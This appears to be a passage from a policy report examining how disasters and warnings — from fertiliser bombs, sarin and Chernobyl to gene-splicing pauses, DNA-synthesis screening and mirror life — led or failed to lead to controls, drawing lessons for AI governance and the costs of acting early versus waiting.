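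Public comments on the proposed rule for ammonium nitrate sales closed on 1 December 2011. Officials were still reviewing them nearly four years later, according to Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015). During that review, in April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The disaster raised questions about safe storage rather than sales to terrorists, and it did not lead officials to finish the sales rule.

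In June 2019 CISA released a technical study and asked for comments again. DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025), published almost 17 years after the legal deadline, listed the rule among its "long-term actions" and gave the date of the next step as "To Be Determined". The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that this category is for rules on which agencies do not expect to act soon.

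One plausible cause of the long delay is that a rule on fertiliser affects farmers and dealers across the country, whereas only a few hundred laboratories hold the listed pathogens. Many of those farmers and dealers are in states whose politicians listen closely to farmers. Another plausible cause is that the proposal has become less suited to the threat, because it would cover one fertiliser but not the other ingredients of home-made explosives. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) noted that people could buy such ingredients legally in hardware, drug and garden shops or online, and cited attacks in France, Belgium and Britain.

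Another American programme covered ammonium nitrate where companies stored it but did not control its sale. Since 2007 DHS had required security measures at high-risk chemical sites. Its list of more than 300 chemicals included ammonium nitrate in explosive form, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program* (2008).

Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023, although the House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it. Controls need continuing political support, and in 2023 no new attack had renewed it. After the lapse, companies could no longer have staff checked against the terrorist watchlist, which they cannot consult themselves. *Chemical Security* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that CISA's staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. GAO recommended restoring a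 voluntary system of checks. DHS disagreed, although CISA's own officials had called the loss of checks a serious gap.

### Sarin in Tokyo and precursors in Europe

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on five subway trains in Tokyo. More than 5,000 people sought medical treatment. Japan had no law that specifically forbade private individuals to make sarin until it passed one a month later.

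The attack may have hurried some governments into joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it could not have caused the treaty, which governments had signed in January 1993. Japan promulgated its law to carry out the convention on 5 April 1995, 16 days after the attack, so officials must have drafted most of it earlier. Japan ratified the treaty that September.

The attack's effect on other countries is harder to judge. Fewer than 30 states had ratified when it took place, and about 47 had done so by the end of the year. Some of the increase would have come anyway, since governments had spent the previous two years preparing the necessary laws.

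The United States did not ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention until two years after the Tokyo sarin attack of March 1995. Supporters cited the attack as a reason to ratify, but in September 1996 they withdrew the treaty from a Senate vote they expected to lose. The following month Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which meant that the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. A country outside it would have no seat on the governing council, and its chemical companies would face limits on trade. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before this deadline, which explains the timing of the vote better than the attack does.

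European governments took longer than Japan to restrict the ingredients of home-made bombs, but they got further than the United States. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004 and 52 in London in 2005, EU governments agreed in 2008 on a plan to improve the security of explosives. The European Commission proposed a regulation on precursors, the chemicals used to make explosives, in September 2010. Ten months later, a far-right extremist killed eight people with a fertiliser bomb in Oslo and shot 69 more on the island of Utøya. The attack came too late to prompt the proposal, but it may have helped it pass. The EU adopted the regulation in January 2013 and applied it from September 2014.

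The regulation restricted sales of certain chemicals to the general public above set concentrations and required sellers to report suspicious purchases and thefts. Member states could still let people buy some of the chemicals with a licence or by registering, so the rules differed between countries. Bombers used home-made explosives again in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. A stricter regulation, adopted in 2019 and applied since February 2021, ended the registration option and required sellers to check that business customers had a professional need for the chemicals.

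Several EU member states already restricted these chemicals in different ways, so the Commission could present a common rule as a way to help trade as well as security, an advantage American officials did not have. Even a chemical supplier that opposes any control may prefer one set of rules to several.

### Reactor accidents and a pandemic

A national law needs only one government to act, while an international agreement needs many, some of which may not have suffered any harm. The Option Space compares several crises in nuclear power, the environment and public health to see when they lead to international agreements. The aim is to learn whether a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger credible, would lead governments to cooperate on AI.

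| Crisis | Deaths | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too few to measure | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within three months, later cancer deaths disputed | Two treaties within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Radiation deaths probably too few to detect | Non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Millions | Pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

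A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, and about 140,000 people left the area of their own accord. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Foreign governments sent observers and asked for reports but saw no need for a treaty, since the accident had exposed failings that the Americans could correct at home. AI Impacts adds that American safety rules had already been getting stricter and companies had already cancelled many planned reactors, so the accident mostly strengthened an existing trend.

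The Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. In September governments adopted one convention that obliges states to give early warning of a nuclear accident and another on providing help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could organise the talks because it had lawyers and nuclear experts and because both the Soviet Union and Western states already belonged to it. Building a new organisation during the Cold War would probably have taken years.

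After Three Mile Island, the IAEA drew up voluntary guidelines on emergency help and on sharing information about radiation that crosses borders, which it published in 1984 and 1985. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to turn them into binding conventions. The conventions did not cover how to build and run a safe reactor, and governments did not adopt a treaty on that until 1994.

Fukushima is the most revealing comparison, although The Option Space gives it only a sentence. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the plant's cooling systems, causing an accident that received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl. Although the IAEA was still in place and the source of the radiation was clear, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding duty to improve older reactors, but the United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 governments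 settled for a declaration.

The larger effects of Fukushima were national. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, and Germany decided to close its own for good. Germany could return to an existing plan, because in 2002 it had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and its government had weakened that law only months before the accident.

COVID-19 killed far more people than all the reactor accidents combined. Earlier outbreaks had led to some changes, including stronger reporting duties after SARS in 2003. In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which they adopted in May 2025. The treaty has no enforcement body, and governments postponed deciding how to share pathogen samples. Governments could work through the World Health Organization throughout, but countries competed for vaccines, the United States and China blamed each other, and scientists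 could not settle whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory.

The Option Space uses these cases to identify five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a crisis: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. Chernobyl met all five. Three Mile Island lacked cross-border harm, and COVID-19 lacked a clear cause and aligned interests.

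The conditions are reasonable, but the evidence for them is thin. The Option Space uses well-documented cases that are often mentioned in debates about AI and whose outcomes were already known. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, far more than the number of cases, so the comparison cannot show which conditions matter most. Aligned interests are especially hard to judge independently, because the usual evidence that governments' interests were aligned is that they agreed. The Option Space calls the list "a rough map" and not a predictive model.

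Some agreements met few of the conditions. India's 1974 nuclear test harmed nobody but still led to export guidelines, and the treaties on Antarctica and outer space did not follow a disaster. At most, the conditions describe when a disaster is likely to lead to a treaty, and they do not explain how treaties come about without one.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

A handful of famous disasters cannot show what would have happened without them. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses a better sample. American states make most of the country's gun laws, and mass shootings occur in some states and years but not others, so states without a shooting serve as a comparison.

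The data cover 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014, along with 169 mass shootings. A shooting counted only if the attacker killed at least four people, including at least three who were not the attacker's relatives or partners, and the shooting was unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. The model for the expected number of bills or laws in state s and year t is

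E(y) = exp(αₛ + λₜ + δₛt + β·Shootₛ,ₜ₋₁ + γXₛₜ)

αₛ stands for the state's usual level of activity, λₜ for changes that affect the whole country in a given year, and δₛt for the state's own trend. X covers other influences, such as unemployment and whether the legislature was meeting. Shoot indicates whether the state had a mass shooting in the previous year, so β measures the effect of a shooting. For example, a β of 0.14 means about 15 percent more bills, because exp(0.14) is about 1.15.

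Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting led to 15 percent more gun bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 percent. When they assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, the effect disappeared.

Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 percent of gun deaths in the period. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting affects the number of bills as much as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. News coverage is a likely reason. An extra hour of gun-related stories on the national evening news after a shooting was associated with 13 percent more bills, but deadlier shootings also receive more coverage, so the effects of coverage and death toll are hard to separate.

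Luca and colleagues found that in states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115 percent in the year after a mass shooting. Mass shootings had no significant effect on the laws enacted where Democrats were in control, or on the number of laws tightening restrictions in the sample as a whole. The researchers hired people who did not know the purpose of the study to read summaries of the laws and decide whether each one tightened or loosened the rules.

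Legislators disagreed about what shootings proved. Many Democrats see a shooting as evidence that guns are too easy to get, while many Republicans conclude that too few law-abiding people nearby were armed. Luca and colleagues quote a Texas Republican who said that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns".

The findings on enacted laws are less certain than those on bills. The two readers of each law disagreed about nearly half of them and agreed that others were neutral or unclear, so Luca and colleagues could use only 37 percent. The method also cannot detect any nationwide effect of a shooting, since it would appear in the comparison states too. Shootings that killed ten or more people seemed to produce more laws tightening restrictions under both parties, but this result depends on just 11 cases in which a state had such a shooting in a given year.

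The February 2018 shooting that killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, fits that exception. Within a month the state's Republican legislature had raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts take guns from people judged dangerous. The following year, also in response to the shooting, it passed a law that allowed more teachers to carry guns.

Organisation may explain some of the difference between the parties. For most of the period, gun-rights groups had far more members than groups that wanted stricter laws, and their supporters were more likely to write to politicians or give money. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter laws to be better prepared in future, with specific policies ready to promote whenever the issue made the news.

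Gun laws are an imperfect guide to controls on new technologies. Tens of millions of Americans own guns, the Constitution protects their right to own them, and voters have held firm views on gun control for decades. A new technology may have few users and no settled party positions, in which case a disaster could influence public opinion more.

### The wrong suspect and the wrong rule

Officials start paying attention within hours of an attack, but they may not learn who or what caused it for years. Nine months before the Tokyo attack, the sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. Chemists identified the sarin within days, but police failed to connect the attack to Aum. They focused instead on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called for help after the gas poisoned his wife, and newspapers treated him as the culprit. Japan did not pass a law against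 sarin until after Aum's deadly attack in Tokyo.

Disagreement about what caused a harm can also delay controls, even when everyone accepts that the harm is real. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that suspicion of a laboratory leak in Wuhan had led to some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but no significant policy change. The United States restricted federal funding for such research in May 2025, more than five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, when scientists still disagreed about the virus's origin.

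Congress passed the pathogen rules in 2002, while the FBI was still looking for the sender of the anthrax letters. Many people assumed that the sender was an outsider who had stolen or bought the bacteria. In 2008 the FBI concluded that he was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

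If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, an insider, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the rules that followed did little to address how the attack happened. They excluded people with serious criminal records or links to terrorism. Ivins had neither, and he kept his access to dangerous pathogens for years after the new checks began. The government did not require laboratories to assess whether staff were suitable to handle the most dangerous agents, and to keep reviewing them, until 2012, 11 years after the letters and four years after the FBI named him.

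## Controls prompted by warnings instead of disasters

Larry Wayne Harris's order of plague bacteria harmed no one, but it led Congress to act. Governments and scientists have responded to even smaller warnings: a calculation, a successful experiment, a newspaper stunt and a Hollywood film.

| Warning | First control | Delay | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on nuclear chain reactions, February 1939 | American physicists' censorship of fission papers, June 1940 | 16 months | Lasted until the government took over; Soviet spies got around it |
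| Biologists' concern about gene splicing, June 1973 | Pause on some experiments, July 1974 | 13 months | Federal guidelines replaced it in 1976, then grew looser |
| *WarGames*, June 1983 | US directive on computer security, September 1984 | 15 months | Congress removed most civilian computers from it in 1987 |
| Mail-order smallpox fragment, June 2006 | Voluntary US guidance on DNA orders, October 2010 | 4 years 4 months | Stronger rules for federally funded researchers, due in full in 2027 |
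| Bird-flu experiments, September 2011 | Researchers' pause, January 2012 | 4 months | Ended after a year |
| Paper on mirror life, December 2024 | Voluntary halt proposed in the same paper | None | Still voluntary at the end of 2025 |

### Fission research, 1939–1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected that most people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

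The discovery of fission made the danger more plausible. If a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps explode. On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading French nuclear physicist, suggesting that nobody publish if fission did release enough neutrons (the letter is included in Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*). He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a plan. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

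Enrico Fermi, the most eminent nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. Fermi still agreed to delay Columbia's papers. Szilard's allies then won promises of help from physicists in Washington and Britain. They proposed that journals accept papers as usual, to record who had made a discovery first, but delay printing them.

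Joliot refused in early April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account, attributes his refusal to a letter already in print, but Weart found several other reasons. Joliot believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, since as far as he knew, two refugees with little standing at Columbia were promoting it. His team published an estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

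A second attempt to restrict publication of fission research succeeded after war broke out in Europe. Szilard withheld one of his own papers, and Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would suit a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a national research committee to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. He promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. Within weeks, his committee controlled all American publication on fission without any government order.

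Scholars disagree about how much the secrecy achieved. Hatz reports that Grace found limited or ambiguous success at best, while Ord stresses that Soviet spies penetrated the later bomb project. The secrecy also aroused suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing fission research, and he warned Stalin. Weart makes a good case that the withheld carbon measurement could have helped Germany. But secrecy controlled only who had the knowledge, and the countries that kept the secret went on to build and use the bomb.

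### Gene splicing and bird flu

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. Paul Berg of Stanford University put off one of his own experiments. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of work, and no one is known to have broken the pause.

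About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause on most experiments and to require stricter safety measures where the estimated risk was higher. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the guidelines also required institutions to set up committees to oversee the work.

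NIH's guidelines applied only to institutions it funded, and Congress passed none of the several bills that would have covered companies. As experiments continued without the feared outbreaks, NIH loosened the rules, beginning in 1978. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been unjustified. His criticism benefits from safety evidence that nobody had in 1974. NIH could correct the rules quickly because they were guidelines and not a statute. Asilomar is a better precedent for preventing accidents than for preventing attacks, because the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

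Biologists paused their work again in 2012. The previous September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had announced that his laboratory had made a form of the H5N1 flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. A team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked both teams to publish without the details needed to repeat the work.

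In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which they later extended to a year. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his paper abroad, then granted it. Journals had published both papers in full by June.

The American government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, and lifted the pause in December 2017 when it introduced a new review process. In July 2026 it ended federal funding for work that makes pathogens more dangerous, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The new policy generally allows purely computational research, including the use of AI to design biological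 agents. The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 probably contributed more to the policy than the bird-flu papers, which were almost 15 years old by then.

### A film and a presidential directive

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it that month and asked General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, whether such a thing could happen. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Vessey told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

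In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers. It gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The directive also covered sensitive but unclassified information, so the NSA gained influence over computers in civilian departments.

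Many members of Congress did not want the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, overseeing civilian computers. Congress still agreed that computers needed to be secured, but the Computer Security Act of 1987 ended the NSA's broad authority and gave responsibility for most civilian computers to the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

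It is hard to know how much *WarGames* contributed to the directive. In the summer of 1983, teenagers from Milwaukee broke into dozens of real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Those break-ins would have worried officials even without the film. Experts had also been warning about such problems for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described the weaknesses of shared computers in 1967, and the film's writers consulted him. *WarGames* brought a problem that Ware already understood to the attention of a president who could order a review.

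### DNA orders, 2002–2026

In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made a live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. According to Epstein and colleagues, one of the scientists said they meant it as a warning about terrorism. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and the government's own biosecurity advisers later recommended repealing the law.

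Most suppliers of synthetic DNA had no legal duty to check what they were selling. In 2005, *New Scientist* magazine approached 16 of them and found that some made almost no checks (*Your bioweapon is in the mail*, 2005). The following year James Randerson, a journalist at the British newspaper *The Guardian*, tried to buy some. He told the bioengineer Drew Endy that he wanted to see how easily a would-be terrorist could assemble a dangerous organism (Endy, *May 2006 correspondance between James Randerson and Drew Endy*, 2006).

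Randerson used an invented company name to order a 78-letter piece of smallpox DNA, from a genome of about 185,000 letters, and had it sent to a house in London. Scientists had advised him on how to make the fragment harmless. *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (Morton, 2006) reports that the supplier, VH Bio, did not screen the order. Down To Earth's *DNA sequences of smallpox and other pathogens available online* reports that VH Bio's chairman said no regulation required background checks and that the company would comply if one did.

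Carlson (2006), in *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes*, called Randerson's article neither well reported nor particularly useful. A short fragment would leave a terrorist very far from a working smallpox virus, but Randerson had shown that a supplier did not check its orders, a problem that companies could fix.

Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer to agree on common checks. They may have moved faster because of the article, but companies and scientists had already discussed screening at a conference in May. Epstein and colleagues write that the founders wanted sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened, and hoped to avoid more laws like the one on smallpox. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Another consortium, founded in 2009, still sets standards for its members.

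In December 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers proposed common screening standards and said that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010, which was easier to update and did not require a regulator. A 2015 review found that most suppliers followed it. But screening became a growing financial burden as DNA prices fell, because suspicious orders still needed expensive experts to review them and suppliers that skipped the checks could charge less.

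Concern about AI revived the 2006 proposal. In an October 2023 order on AI, President Joe Biden told officials to write a screening framework. The resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that complied with the framework. Nine days later, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days.

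The replacement took 15 months longer than he had allowed. While it was overdue, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The White House issued its policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms:

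- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, send orders of 50 or more letters to a screening service that NIST has tested, and keep records for at least eight years.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) identifies outside verification as the main change, because the 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

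The policy still does not cover private buyers, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills to cover the whole market are before both houses of Congress. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Endy told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but that he doubted NIST would have the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one of many measures and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

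Europe's planned rules are broader but further from taking effect. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5 percent of global annual revenue. Ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect adoption in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. More than 20 years after the first warnings, neither the United States nor the EU legally requires every supplier to screen its orders.

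Mehta and Hopkins argue that a policy window has opened in the United States. They count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022, and attribute the change to Covid-19, the risk from AI and the industry's unusual support for being regulated. Most of the 18 are reports, letters and bills, so the count is better evidence of growing attention than of growing control. A workable proposal had existed since 2006, which suggests that a lack of urgency held the government back.

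### What made a warning persuasive

The people who gave the most effective warnings often had something to lose by giving them. Berg postponed his own research, and the flu researchers stopped experiments they had defended as important. Szilard had less standing than Breit, but he too withheld work that would have established his reputation. Randerson had no scientific authority, but he was persuasive because he could show people the vial. *New Scientist* had reported much the same weakness seven months earlier, with less effect.

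Controls were also easier to establish when only a few people had to agree. Breit needed agreement only from the editors of a handful of journals, and NIH could set conditions on its own grants. Joliot, by contrast, could defeat Szilard's first plan almost single-handedly. Screening has become harder to organise since 2006 because there are more suppliers and because laboratories can now buy machines that make DNA on site.

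A modest first step made agreement easier. Delaying a paper or an experiment is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a line of research, and people can reverse the decision if the danger turns out to be small. But everyone may settle for that first step. Voluntary screening satisfied officials for more than a decade, even though their advisers had recommended stronger rules before it began.

Some warnings have led to expensive controls. AI Impacts lists the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 as a warning that contributed to two treaties, the Vienna Convention of that year and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March, two months before scientists published the discovery, so the hole can help explain only the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to cut production of the chemicals responsible. Chemists had predicted the damage in 1974, a small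 number of companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes seemed likely to be available soon.

These cases cannot show how often warnings work, because people remember the ones that led to action. Ware was a respected expert, but his 1967 warning had little effect for years. Szilard was right about chain reactions in 1935, but his colleagues had reasonable grounds for doubting him, and organising secrecy around every similar theory would have wasted effort.

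### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in the journal *Science* against creating one unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

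Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought making one would take at least another decade and a large investment.

The call to halt work towards mirror cells had several advantages. Some signatories had worked towards such cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that goal. Few laboratories had the skills to make the cells, and no company depended on them. The halt would also spare most current research, because the signatories did not object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting medicines.

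Sceptics reply that the danger is speculative and that a mirror bacterium might starve, since much of the food available to it would have the wrong handedness. The group answered that some nutrients have no handedness and could support growth. No one can settle the question by making the organism, so the evidence will have to come from indirect studies.

Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. By the end of that year no government had written the halt into law, and it depended on researchers and the organisations that fund them. The scientists mainly disagreed about how far research should be allowed to go, because some of the more complex mirror-image components that could be useful in medicine would also bring researchers closer to creating a mirror cell.

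## The costs of acting early and of waiting

Work on mirror bacteria is easy to halt because nobody has made any, and for the same reason nobody can be sure how dangerous they would be. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive.

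### Cars, chemicals and reactors

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but changing cars meant changing the many things that had come to depend on them. Weapons become entrenched in a similar way as armies stockpile them and plan around them.

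Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would come to light quickly and be easy to fix. He recommended, for instance, keeping several technical options available and building systems from many small units instead of a few very large ones. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage less with his practical advice.

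Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. He thinks the solution is to accept that predictability is a matter of degree. An electric car was a new technology in 1990, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

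The record of regulation supports Croy. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety rules and finds that the dilemma was often milder than Collingridge feared. A new product can cause a kind of harm that regulators already understand. They know what exhaust does to people's lungs, for example, even if they don't understand a new engine. With nuclear power and civil aviation, the problem was that the chance of a disaster was hard to calculate. But there were few reactors, airliners came in standard designs, and skilled organisations ran both, so regulators could require several layers of protection without knowing exactly which one would matter.

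The dilemma was most severe where the harm came from a mechanism nobody had known about. The chemicals that damage the ozone layer seemed safe until 1974, and by then whole industries used them. Parson also expects trouble with broad technologies, such as AI and synthetic biology, whose risks depend on how people choose to use them.

People can often foresee harm from a dual-use technology but not the form that harm will take, as with the 1899 ban on gas projectiles.

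Where waiting is too dangerous, Parson would accept controls that may prove too strict, provided officials can tighten or loosen them as they learn more. This would shift power from elected politicians to technical experts, which he acknowledges is a serious drawback.

### Losses on both sides

Waiting has value when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming. A government that bans a technology today may destroy research teams and businesses that it cannot bring back if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If it waits a few years, it can find out whether the danger is real before deciding on a ban.

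Irreversibility can be a reason to wait or to act early, and *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) analyses both cases. A power station that installs a filter can't recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which favours waiting, but some pollution stays in the environment for a very long time, which favours installing the filter early. Which reason is stronger depends largely on how quickly knowledge improves and harm develops. In climate policy, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists are learning fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden, permanent damage favour early action.

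Like deaths from a weapon, the spread of knowledge about how to make one is irreversible. A government can close a laboratory years after it opened, but it can't make people forget a published method for altering a virus.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to control a new technology now or wait until it knows more. The numbers are invented:

- The danger is real with probability 0.25.
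- If it is real, there is a 4 percent chance each year that it causes damage of 1,000.
- A control halves that chance and costs 6 a year.
- Everyone learns the truth after 3 years. The calculation covers those 3 years and the 10 that follow, and gives every year equal weight.

If the danger is real, it causes expected damage of 40 a year (4 percent of 1,000). The control prevents 20 of this and costs 6, a net gain of 14 a year. But before anyone knows whether the danger is real, the control prevents only 5 a year on average (a quarter of 20), which is less than its cost.

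If the control would work just as well later, the government should wait. Acting now costs 18 over the first three years and saves 15, a net loss of 3. After that, the choice makes no difference, because either way the government will have a control if the danger is real and none if it isn't.

The answer changes if the technology spreads in the meantime, so that a late control cuts the yearly chance of damage by a tenth instead of a half. A late control would then prevent damage of 4 a year at a cost of 6, so it would not be worth adopting even if the danger were real. An early control keeps its full effect. If the danger is real, it gains 14 a year for ten years, or 140 in total. The average gain is a quarter of that, or 35. After subtracting the 3 lost in the first three years, acting now is better than waiting by 32.

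But governments don't always lift controls that have become pointless. If this government would never lift an early control, it has a 75 percent chance of spending 60 over ten years on a danger that does not exist. That reduces the expected value of acting now by 45, which makes waiting the better choice again, by 13.

The table shows the expected gain from each choice compared with never having a control.

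| Assumption | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late control works as well as an early one | 32 | 35 | Wait, by 3 |
| A late control is too weak to be worth adopting | 32 | 0 | Act now, by 32 |
| As above, but nobody ever lifts an early control | −13 | 0 | Wait, by 13 |

The minimum probability of danger that justifies early action also varies, from 9 percent in the second case to 30 percent in the first and third. The threshold is 30 percent in the third case because a control that nobody will ever lift has to be justified by what people know today.

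Few real controls are certain to last forever. With these numbers, acting early is still better in the third case if a useless control has less than about a 71 percent chance of surviving (32 divided by 45). A government can lower that chance by giving the control an expiry date, but a useful control may then lapse too, as the American chemical security programme did in 2023.

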